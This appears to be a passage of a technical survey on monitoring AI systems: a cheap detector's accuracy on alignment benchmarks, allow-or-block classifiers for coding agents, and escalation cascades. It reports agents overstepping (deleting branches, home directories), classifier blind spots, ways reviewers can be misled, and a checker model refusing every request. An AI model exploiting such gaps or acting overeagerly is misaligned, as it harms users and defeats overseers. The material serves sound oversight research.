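Jev also takes its definitions at run time, but it costs little and gives no reasoning. Guo and colleagues built RLCDAlignBench to test whether Jev could detect ten kinds of failure. They ran five small open-weight models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on 44 existing benchmarks and collected 7,193 cases. The labels came from each benchmark's own scorer, which was a fixed rule for 20 benchmarks and a model judge for the other 24.

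Poor detection could come from a badly worded question or from missing information, which need different fixes, so the team varied the two separately. By default, Jev saw the tested model's input and output. The researchers could add one field, such as the model's hidden instructions, and compare results on the same cases with the same question.

The generic question was a template, such as "Does the response exhibit …?", followed by a short description of the failure. For sycophancy, the description was "shifting its answer toward the belief the user states in question". Targeted questions were more detailed. Some added definitions and examples, some reused the original judge's instructions, and some split the judgement into parts.

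Six benchmarks had too few cases of one class to score, and seven others didn't allow the generic question in yes/no form. On the remaining 31, the generic question had a median AUROC of 0.886.

| Failure | Benchmarks | Median AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with a jailbreak | 3 | 0.965 |
| Following an injected instruction | 4 | 0.962 |
| Deception | 4 | 0.949 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 1 | 0.893 |
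| Reward hacking | 3 | 0.870 |
| Power seeking | 1 | 0.861 |
| Hallucination | 6 | 0.823 |
| Privacy violation | 4 | 0.808 |
| Social bias | 2 | 0.782 |
| Sycophancy | 3 | 0.726 |

Each row covers so few benchmarks that the order of the rows means little. The overall result is more reliable. Jev had seen no labels from these benchmarks, but on 25 of the 31 it beat both a simple word-based classifier trained on the benchmark's own labels and a rule based on response length.

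Targeted wording raised the median AUROC by only 0.006, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.004 to 0.015. Each benchmark had 15 to 40 ways of asking targeted questions and combining the answers, and the best of so many will look good partly by luck. The researchers therefore chose the best one on half the cases and scored it on the other half. Choosing and scoring on the same cases would have added another 0.008, which is more than the 0.006 gain.

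Keeping the probabilities mattered more than the wording. When the researchers used only Jev's top answer, AUROC usually fell by 0.06 to 0.09. Splitting the judgement into several yes/no answers and combining them by rule did even more harm, scoring below the best single targeted question on nine of ten benchmarks, with a median loss of 0.137. For example, if Jev gives each of three questions a 0.45 probability of yes for one conversation and 0.05 for another, a threshold of 0.5 gives both conversations three noes, although the first is much more suspicious.

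### Failures that the reply alone can't show

Suppose a user asks which river is the longest in France and adds, "I think it's the Rhône." The model replies, "It's the Rhône." The right answer is the Loire. A detector given only the reply can identify the error, but it cannot detect that the model agreed with the user. If it is also given the user's message, it can detect the agreement, but the model might have given the same answer without the user's opinion. To distinguish sycophancy from an honest mistake, the detector also needs the model's answer to the question when the user gives no opinion.

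Guo and colleagues call such failures relational because whether they occurred depends on something outside the reply. For deception, this is the model's beliefs or goal, and for prompt injection, it is an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output.

Adding a reference helped most clearly on PrivacyLens, which tests whether an AI agent reveals private information. The generic question's AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.95 when Jev also saw the list of secrets. This is partly because the benchmark labels a case a failure only if the agent revealed something on the list, so giving Jev the list also gives it the criterion for the label. A company with its own list of confidential items could expect a similar benefit for those items. But the 0.95 isn't evidence that Jev recognises privacy violations in general, since the benchmark labels a real leak of anything else harmless.

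The team found less benefit from context that a deployed monitor might have and that doesn't define the label. Such context clearly helped in only one of seven comparisons, where telling Jev the model's hidden deceptive goal raised AUROC from 0.926 to 0.976. In three of the seven, Jev already had the information in another form, so adding it was unlikely to help. The data were also limited. On one reward-hacking test, supplying the real goal and the reward that the model could exploit raised AUROC by 0.098, but with only ten failures among 39 cases, the confidence interval ran from −0.002 to 0.246. These results don't rule out useful gains from context.

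Extra information can also make a detector measure the wrong thing. On one sycophancy benchmark, giving the detector the correct answer raised its AUROC from 0.540 to 0.941. But the benchmark's label recorded whether the answer was wrong, regardless of whether the model had deferred to the user. When the team relabelled the answers by whether they moved towards the user's suggestion, giving the detector the correct answer lowered its AUROC from 0.712 to 0.288.

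The reversal occurred because Jev graded correctness once it had the correct answers. Without any opinion from the user, the small model got 44 of 50 questions wrong, so most of its opportunities to defer came when the user suggested the right answer. Deferring then made its answer correct, and Jev gave these cases low scores. An overseer can get a more useful reference for sycophancy by asking the model the same question without the user's opinion.

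### Good ranking with poor thresholds

Jev often ranked cases well but gave probabilities that were far too low or too high for a particular benchmark, which led to the median calibration error (ECE) of 0.168 that Tang and Zheng reported. Small samples explain part of the error, because even perfectly calibrated probabilities would have had a median ECE of 0.074 on test sets of these sizes. But on 24 of the 31 benchmarks, the error was larger than chance could easily explain.

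Most of the error came from missing the base rate. An average of absolute gaps can't be smaller than the overall gap, so

ECE ≥ |average probability − base rate|

Jev's average probability typically missed the base rate by 0.125, which guarantees an ECE of at least 0.125.

A single conversation doesn't reveal how common failures are in the set it came from. Suppose a reply contains a phrase that is four times as likely in failures as in harmless replies. By Bayes' rule, the odds of failure are

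odds after seeing the phrase = 4 × base rate / (1 − base rate)

If a reply's score is four times as likely for a failure as for a non-failure, the probability that the reply is a failure still depends on the base rate. When half of all replies are failures, the odds are 4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.80. When 5% are failures, the probability is 0.17, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag the reply only in the first case. Changing the base rate multiplies the odds for every reply by the same factor, so the order of the replies stays the same and so does AUROC.

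A default threshold can work very badly, as it did in a test of whether a model gives in to attempts to hijack its instructions. Jev's AUROC was 0.953, but its F1 was only 0.095 at a threshold of 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flags that are correct and the share of failures caught. An F1 this low means that Jev missed at least 122 of the 137 failures. Fitting the threshold to labelled cases raised F1 to 0.928.

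Ten labelled cases can be enough to set a threshold because the overseer has to learn only one number. Suppose four failures score 0.41, 0.38, 0.33 and 0.29, and six harmless cases score between 0.03 and 0.22. A threshold of 0.5 misses all four failures, while 0.25 separates the two groups. Across the 31 benchmarks, fitting the threshold on ten random cases raised the median F1 from 0.706 to 0.793. A standard method that estimates the base rate without labels lowered the median F1, so the probabilities must have had problems other than a shifted base rate.

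The benefit came mostly from four benchmarks with rule-based labels, where Jev ranked cases well but rarely scored a failure above 0.5. On the eight benchmarks whose labels the team considered validated, fitting the threshold on ten cases lowered F1 by 0.025. Ten labels are therefore more useful for checking whether a threshold of 0.5 misses most failures than for moving the threshold every time.

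Random sampling also works much less well when failures are rare. In a typical benchmark here, about 40% of the cases were failures. If only 1% of a company's conversations were failures, a random sample of ten would contain none about 90% of the time. The overseer would have to find failures another way, such as by labelling the highest-scoring cases, which gives a biased picture of the rest.

### Agreement with people, and cost

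The team could compare Jev with human raters on two datasets, both about compliance with harmful requests. In StrongREJECT, five people had rated each of 1,360 responses. Jev, using a generic question, matched their median rating about as closely as the benchmark's usual judge, GPT-4o mini, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.809 and 0.811 respectively. When Jev and GPT-4o mini disagreed, the human raters agreed with Jev in 57 of 116 cases. Jev ranked the responses better, with an AUROC of 0.971 compared with 0.929 for GPT-4o mini.

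Although the totals are similar, Jev agreed with people less than the judge did on responses written by GPT-3.5 (0.668 against 0.790), and no choice of threshold closed the gap. An overseer who switches to a new chatbot should therefore check the detector again on the new chatbot's replies.

On the other dataset, HarmBench, Jev agreed with individual annotators about as well as they agreed with each other (0.748 versus 0.736). With HarmBench's own classifier prompt, Jev matched the majority in 95.7% of cases where all three annotators agreed and 70.8% of cases where they didn't. These are good results for jailbreaks, but they are not evidence that Jev agrees with people about sycophancy or deception, where the lack of a reference to check against is a bigger problem.

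One pass over the 19 benchmarks that normally use a paid model judge cost $0.30 with Jev and $18.96 with the judges, a 63-fold difference. Part of this difference came from the judges' high prices. When all the judges were repriced at GPT-4o mini's rates and Jev answered only the generic question, Jev was 12 times cheaper overall and 3.3 times cheaper on the median benchmark. A typical call included about 11 questions.

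### Faulty labels and small models

When Jev's confident answer contradicted a label, the label was sometimes wrong. One prompt-injection benchmark hid a second task in the text and was supposed to record whether the model followed it, but it counted a failure only if the model also solved that task correctly. In 83 of the 89 cases labelled "no failure", the model had followed the hidden instruction and got the answer wrong. Jev's AUROC was 0.231 on the original label and 0.975 on a corrected one, although the corrected set contained only seven cases without a failure.

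The audit found label problems serious enough to affect the verdicts on eight benchmarks:

- On a test of whether a model praises a user's argument too readily, half of the replies labelled as uncritical named a flaw in their first sentence.
- Four benchmarks used scenes from text-based games. Their labels depended on annotated consequences that neither the scene nor the options revealed.
- On a test of whether a model admits that it can't answer, two judge models with the same instructions agreed on only half of the unanswerable questions.

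Disagreements between Jev and the labels are an easy way to find suspicious labels, but only one person classified the disagreements. Jev was wrong in about a quarter of the 311 cases reviewed, and in 35% after excluding two benchmarks that supplied nearly half of the cases. The method also can't find wrong labels that Jev agrees with. These shared errors could inflate Jev's results on the 20 benchmarks whose labels nobody had validated. Its median AUROC was 0.949 on those benchmarks and 0.872 on the eight with validated labels, but the eight covered different tasks and may have been harder.

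The results also depend on which models produced the failures. Models with 2 to 7 billion parameters may fail in obvious ways, while a stronger model could hide a false claim in an otherwise accurate answer. In one test, the small model never tampered with its grading instructions in 50 attempts, so Jev had nothing to detect. None of the models had been trained to avoid Jev's flags, and a model trained that way could produce failures that are much harder to rank.

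## Allow-or-block checks on a coding agent's actions

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run commands on a user's computer, so a bad command can delete files or leak a password before anyone notices. These agents used to ask the user before most risky actions. Both companies now offer a mode in which a second model decides whether to allow or block each one. In the companies' own tests, these checks caught most dangerous actions and blocked few harmless ones. The checks did much worse in outside tests where the user's request didn't state the limits of the task.

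### One command through auto mode

Anthropic introduced its version, auto mode, in March 2026, and current versions of Claude Code start in it by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated parallel versions of the code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. In auto mode, that command goes through these steps:

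1. Claude Code compares it with the user's own rules and with a built-in list of tools that can't change anything, such as file search. Deleting branches isn't on the list. Auto mode also suspends any user rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as one that permits every Python command.
2. Edits to files in the project folder need no further check, because the user can review them with version control. Deleting branches on a server isn't such an edit.
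3. The command therefore goes to the classifier, a separate language model. In the first stage, the classifier writes a single token, "yes" to block or "no" to allow, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking.
4. If the answer is "no", the command runs. If it is "yes", the model reads the same input again and reasons in writing before it gives a final verdict. Here it should block, because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.
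5. The agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to continue.
6. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions by hand.

The last step needs a user, and in March, Claude Code ended the process if none was available. The agent now keeps working without the blocked action, according to Anthropic's current *permission modes* documentation.

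The rule for project files leaves some actions unchecked. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were edits to project files, which the classifier did not check. When the expected command for a cleanup task wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing a file.

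### Judging actions without the agent's explanations

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the results that tools return. Anthropic removes the prose because the agent could otherwise mislead the classifier into a bad decision, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It removes tool results because a file or web page may contain an attacker's instructions.

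Extra text can mislead a real classifier, although Blackwell's theorem implies that it can never hurt an ideal reader. Anthropic tested a classifier on overeager actions, which serve the user's goal but go beyond what the user would approve. The classifier did worse when its input included the prose and tool results. It missed the fewest overeager actions when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked things that the user had plainly asked for.

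A classifier that doesn't see tool results often can't tell what a command refers to. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier doesn't see the query result that shows whose job it is. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* by running nine models in a reconstruction of one product's checker. Even with explicit rules about which jobs the agent could cancel, the models approved 60% of the cancellations that broke those rules. When the models could also see tool results, they approved 4%.

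Anthropic has since given the classifier some of the missing facts through channels that the agent's prose can't influence. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code itself checks for such work and passes the result to the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the system also checks whether a code upload would go to a public, private or trusted destination.

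Because the check judges only actions, it can stop an agent that hides its intentions, provided the action itself breaks a rule. But it will miss a harmless-looking action with a bad purpose, which a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning might catch.

### The results by stage

In March 2026, Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first came from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code, and the second from real sessions in which the agent had overstepped. The third contained synthetic attempts to send out confidential data.

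| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage checks only what the first has flagged, so it can remove flags but not add them. It removed about 95% of the false alarms, but also about 11% of the correct flags on the real overeager actions and 4% of those on the synthetic leaks.

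The 17% miss rate is 9 misses in 52 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% can't be a simple count out of 52, since three misses would be 5.8% and four 7.7%. It may be an average over several runs.

The choice of cases adds uncertainty that the interval doesn't cover. Anthropic took them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on these cases, so its miss rate may be higher on new ones.

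### How often a block is right

If we assume that 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, we can see what the error rates mean in practice.

| | Dangerous actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 9.3 of 10 | 849 of 9,990 | 1% |
| Both stages | 8.3 of 10 | 40 of 9,990 | 17% |

With both stages, about one in six blocks is correct. Compared with the first stage alone, the full system lets through one more dangerous action but avoids about 800 mistaken blocks. The share of correct blocks would rise to about two thirds if 100 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, and fall to 2% if only one were.

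These mistakes are tolerable because the agent usually has to retry only once after each one. If they were independent, they would also rarely trigger the return to manual approval, since it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to produce 20 mistakes, and three in a row would almost never happen. A session that reaches either limit therefore probably has a recurring problem. Anthropic suggests that in such cases the classifier usually lacks information about the user's infrastructure.

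The same arithmetic makes it hard to judge the classifier by how often it blocks actions. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, mistakes alone would produce a denial in about 10% of sessions if each session had 26 harmless actions.

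### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's equivalent, described in *Auto-review*, applies only when Codex asks to do something outside its sandbox, a restricted environment in which it can edit project files and run local commands but can't use the network. A separate Codex agent then approves or denies the request and gives a reason.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates such checks with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review checked the other 720 and denied seven. Codex, the coding agent, found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, it would have interrupted the user 720 times.

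The reviewer has access to more information than Anthropic's classifier. It gets tool results and the messages Codex shows the user, though not Codex's hidden reasoning, and it can look up missing facts with read-only commands. This should help with cases like the cancelled job, but it could also let an attacker's text or the agent's own explanations influence the verdict. In red-teaming, OpenAI found cases where the reviewer could be misled into approving commands.

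On synthetic cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt-injection attacks of three serious kinds, such as stealing secrets. It approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. The 0.9% it denied may not all have been false positives, because users sometimes approve requests carelessly.

Codex interrupts the task after 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews. A user can then approve a particular action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

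Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't protect against a scheming model, which could make its request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox. It also can't help users who turn it off. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said in a statement quoted by Willison that most cases involved full access without Auto-review. The model had tried to set up a temporary folder by redefining the user's home directory, and then deleted the home directory by mistake.

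### Tests with deliberate attacks

Anthropic has also had outside companies attack auto mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of the successful ones to improve the classifier. The miss rate then fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, including a set Anthropic never saw.

A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether instructions hidden in tool results could hijack the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models it tested in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so this result is mostly evidence about the models rather than the classifier. Auto-review made a larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where it cut the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the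 time Anthropic published these figures.

Anthropic commissioned the Trajectory Labs test and published both sets of results itself. Willison, who had predicted a security disaster for coding agents in 2026, hoped the figures were right but wanted more independent confirmation.

### Danger and consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the dangerous action (deleting something or overwriting the project's shared history) but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes) hasn't agreed to overwriting history. Approval of one action also doesn't cover every similar action that follows.

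An allow-or-block verdict depends on how much harm an action could do and whether the user authorised it. Knowing what a command does helps only with judging the harm. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes the risk as one of authorisation rather than capability, because users rarely list what is off-limits.

Independent tests have focused on this problem. On Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks, the classifier missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions it saw, or 81.0% when the file edits that bypassed it are included. Yang and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks in November 2026 with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and a third agent, Qwen Code.

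| Agent | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the three checkers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones. Each checker judged its own agent's actions, so the rows aren't a fair ranking of the products. Repeated runs on Claude Code's 24 actions also varied, with 10 misses in one and 16 in another.

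These rates don't apply to ordinary work, because the tasks deliberately left out the limits on what the agent could do. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete outdated experiment files without saying whose, but under the answer key only the user's own files could be deleted. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule the action broke appeared neither in the request nor in any tool result, so a careful person with the same information could only have guessed or asked.

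Stronger models couldn't supply the missing rules. When Yang and colleagues switched to a stronger checker from the same company, misses didn't fall for Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 with Claude Opus 5.5, but this didn't reflect better judgement, because the model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, mistaken blocks rose from 23 to 134.

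Stating the limits worked much better. Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request, such as one that let the agent delete only a particular user's files in a particular project. Miss rates on the same actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and mistaken blocks fell to 2% or 3%. The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct, which a real user's instructions won't always be. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they also stopped proposing out-of-scope actions, with none in 384 runs.

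Codex's reviewer rates authorisation and risk separately before giving a verdict, and some of its remaining errors came from how it combined the two ratings. In one run with the limits stated, it rated authorisation as low for 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. Of these, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. It approved those 16 despite their low authorisation ratings, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible.

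Claude Code now requires more specific consent. A user who says "you can force-push" (overwrite the shared history) must also name the branch to lift the block. The classifier treats "don't push" from a user as a reason to block, but it reads that instruction from the conversation at each check, so the instruction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic therefore recommends a permanent deny rule for anything that must never happen.

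Clearer rules help typed decision models too. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested such models on 2,643 synthetic tool calls on behalf of a company that makes this kind of check. When each rule had only a one-sentence definition, the decision model Jev caught 89.3% of the hazards but flagged 30.6% of harmless actions. Each action had to pass 23 rules, and a false alarm on any of them interrupted the agent. With examples and counterexamples added to the rules, Jev caught 98.2% of the hazards and flagged 4.8% of harmless actions. A typical check took 0.12 seconds and cost less than 0.05 cents. Language models wrote and labelled the test cases, so real commands may be harder to judge.

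### People as reviewers

The checks replace permission prompts, where a human also chose to allow or block an action. Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence for that, because most commands are harmless. If one in 1,000 commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. The comparison with plans is also inconclusive, because a user may reject a plan only because they want a different solution.

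In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%), while Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

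A gap of 800 to 6 is far too large to be due to chance, and comparing both reviewers on the same commands was sound. But the conditions favoured the classifier. The testers had nothing to lose in someone else's test environment, so they had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own projects. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the test included few of the cases that are hard for the classifier, where the user has said something that resembles consent.

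Anthropic also gives no false positive rates from this experiment. The decline over long sessions may not be due to fatigue alone, because testers who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It makes the classifier, paid for the study, and published the figures in the announcement that made auto mode the default. Anthropic also used the announcement to promote longer autonomous runs and a 25% increase in pull requests. The 13.6% figure is plausible for people who click through prompts with nothing at stake, but probably too low for developers protecting their own work.

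A second comparison used real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users chose the mode themselves. A Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on production systems. If others do the same, manual sessions will include more of the work where serious harm is possible.

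Independent studies also suggest that people often approve actions without looking closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review.

Reading an approval prompt closely doesn't always help, because it may not show what the command will do. Approving "python3 setup.py", for example, approves whatever that script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval of everything, and in 31 the prompts were uninformative.

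For many users, the realistic alternative to a classifier is no review. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for users who skip these checks and "arguably a regression" for those who check every action carefully. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

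People can do well when they have few prompts to review. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved every action by hand, one relied on a model's review, and one set standing rules in advance. Manual approval blocked about 6 percentage points more of the excessive actions than the model did, though a difference that small could be due to chance. With only 18 prompts, reviewers had little time to tire, and more than a third of the prompts deserved a refusal.

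The standing rules did worst, blocking 20 points less than manual approval. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This sent most decisions back to them, and they approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through.

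## Sending uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge or a person

People who have to approve every action often stop reading closely, and having a strong model check everything is expensive. An overseer can let a cheap judge decide the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to a stronger model or a person. In tests with Jev, this cost less than using a strong model alone and was often about as accurate. It rarely did much better than the best single judge, partly because judges often make the same mistakes.

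### When to accept a verdict

C. K. Chow derived the best rule for this choice in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Suppose that accepting a wrong verdict costs 40, a review costs 2, and the reviewer is always right. If a verdict has probability p of being right, accepting it costs 40(1 − p) on average. Accepting is at least as good as a review when

40(1 − p) ≤ 2, so p ≥ 1 − 2/40 = 0.95

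Suppose a review costs 2 and an error costs 40. If a verdict has a probability p = 0.90 of being correct, accepting it without review costs 4 on average, twice as much as a review. At p = 0.98, accepting it costs 0.8, which is less than a review. In general, accepting a verdict costs less than reviewing it when p is above 1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error).

If one kind of error is worse than the other, the two verdicts need different thresholds. Suppose wrongly allowing an action counts as a loss of 40, wrongly blocking it as a loss of 4, and sending the verdict to a stronger judge or a person as a loss of 2. If p is the probability that the verdict is correct, the overseer should accept "allow" when 40(1 − p) ≤ 2, which means p ≥ 0.95, and can accept "block" when 4(1 − p) ≤ 2, which means p ≥ 0.5.

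In the rule, p is the actual chance that a verdict is right. If the judge is overconfident and the verdicts it scores at 0.95 are right only 85% of the time, the average loss from accepting one is 6. The overseer then has to use labelled cases to find the score at which verdicts are right 95% of the time, though an overconfident judge may have no such score.

If the reviewer is wrong on a fraction r of the cases they receive, a review costs 2 + 40r on average and the threshold falls to 0.95 − r. With an error rate of 10%, the threshold is 0.85. The overseer has to measure r on the doubtful cases, because they are usually harder than average.

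A reviewer may also tend to repeat the judge's mistakes. Suppose they never overturn a correct verdict but repeat a share s of the wrong ones. Accepting is then at least as good as a review when

(1 − p)(1 − s) ≤ 0.05

With s = 0.5, the threshold is 0.90. The testers in Anthropic's permission experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so for a reviewer like them, s would be 0.864 and the threshold about 0.63. With s = 0.96, the left side can't exceed 0.04, so no verdict is worth sending for review.

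### Why the two judges need different mistakes

Suppose a cheap judge and a strong judge each make 10 mistakes on the same 100 outputs. The cheap judge sends the strong judge the 30 outputs it is least sure about, which include 8 of its mistakes. The table compares two cases. In one, the strong judge makes the same mistakes as the cheap judge. In the other, the strong judge makes all its mistakes on outputs that the cheap judge gets right, and 3 of those mistakes are among the 30 outputs it receives.

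| | Same mistakes | Different mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in the 70 accepted verdicts | 2 | 2 |
| Mistakes in the 30 escalated verdicts | 8 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 5 |

If both judges make the same mistakes, escalation corrects none of them, though it still costs less than sending all 100 outputs to the strong judge. If they make different mistakes, the combination makes half as many as either judge alone.

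A strong judge that makes fewer mistakes overall must be right on some outputs that the cheap judge gets wrong, so escalation can improve on the cheap judge even if the two share some mistakes. Beating the strong judge is harder, because the cheap judge has to correct more of the strong judge's mistakes than it adds among the accepted outputs. When the two judges make different mistakes, the cheap judge is right on 7 accepted outputs that the strong judge would have got wrong, and wrong on 2 that the strong judge would have got right.

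### Jev with GPT-6 Astra behind it

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested a system of this kind, called a cascade, by having it pick the better answer in each pair. They showed Jev each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities. They accepted Jev's choice if its average probability was 0.9 or above, a threshold they had picked using 96 other pairs. GPT-6 Astra judged the remaining pairs without seeing Jev's verdict.

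In a live run on 510 pairs, the cascade was right on 92.5% and GPT-6 alone on 93.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The cascade escalated 46.5% of pairs and cost 57% as much as GPT-6 alone. Its median response time was 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.10 seconds for GPT-6, but its slowest responses were hardly faster than GPT-6's because an escalated pair waits for both models.

These pairs came from a larger set on which Li and colleagues had already simulated the cascade. The simulation shows how much the savings depend on the task. RewardBench is mostly ordinary preference judgements, while JudgeBench has difficult questions about reasoning, maths, coding and knowledge.

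| | Jev alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340 pairs) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270 pairs) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |

The cascade beat GPT-6 on RewardBench because the two models made different mistakes there and Jev was usually unsure when it was wrong. JudgeBench also suited escalation, because GPT-6 was right on 60 of the 75 pairs that Jev got wrong when it judged all 350 once each.

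Jev's confidence was less reliable on misleading pairs, where the wrong answer was written more elaborately than the right one. Its AUROC for telling Jev's right verdicts from its wrong ones was 0.76 on these pairs, compared with 0.87 when the right answer was more elaborate. On the misleading pairs, 7.9% of verdicts with at least 0.9 confidence were wrong, compared with 1.5% on the easier pairs. With the costs in Chow's example, accepting one of these high-confidence verdicts on a misleading pair would cost 3.2 on average, more than reviewing it. The cascade had to escalate 76% of the misleading pairs to match GPT-6's accuracy on them.

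When Jev judged whether a general answer contained a hallucination without a source to check, its confidence didn't indicate whether its verdict was right. Jev agreed with 53.5% of the human labels, although the average probability of its chosen answer was 0.91. The AUROC of its confidence was 0.498, so no threshold could have helped. A stronger judge wouldn't have helped much either, since GPT-5.4 agreed with only 56% of the labels. In such cases, an overseer needs to find evidence for the judge to use or a person who knows the subject.

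### Choosing a threshold from labelled cases

Many overseers can't quantify how bad an error is, but they can decide how much accuracy they are willing to lose compared with the strong judge, then use a labelled sample to find the cheapest threshold that stays within that limit. Li and colleagues simulated this choice 2,000 times with a limit of two percentage points. When they used the loss measured on the sample, the chosen threshold exceeded the limit on the remaining cases in 40% to 50% of simulations. When they required a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within the limit, the failure rate was about 5% with 96 labelled pairs. Setting a separate threshold for each benchmark reduced that rate to 0.6%.

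They then tried the stricter method on two new sets of difficult questions, using 100 labelled pairs from each. This set the thresholds at 0.95 and 0.99. On the other 570 pairs, the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, while Jev alone scored 76.1%. But it did so by escalating 74% of the pairs, and it cost about three quarters as much as GPT-6.

A threshold is also valid only for the form of question used to set it. When Li and colleagues asked Jev the same question as a Choice and as a Noul, the probabilities differed by 0.055 on average, enough to move many cases across a threshold.

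### Judges that repeat each other's errors

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found much more overlap between judges' errors. They had judges rate texts such as essays and chatbot replies on separate criteria, then compared the ratings with human labels. Jev was the cheap judge, and the fallbacks were three fast, lower-priced language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

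The researchers compared Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven datasets with the three language models' answers. Of the models' 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50% would have. That baseline is high because these models often gave the same wrong answer to other texts with the same criterion and correct label. With a more expensive model from each company, 95% of verdicts repeated Jev's error.

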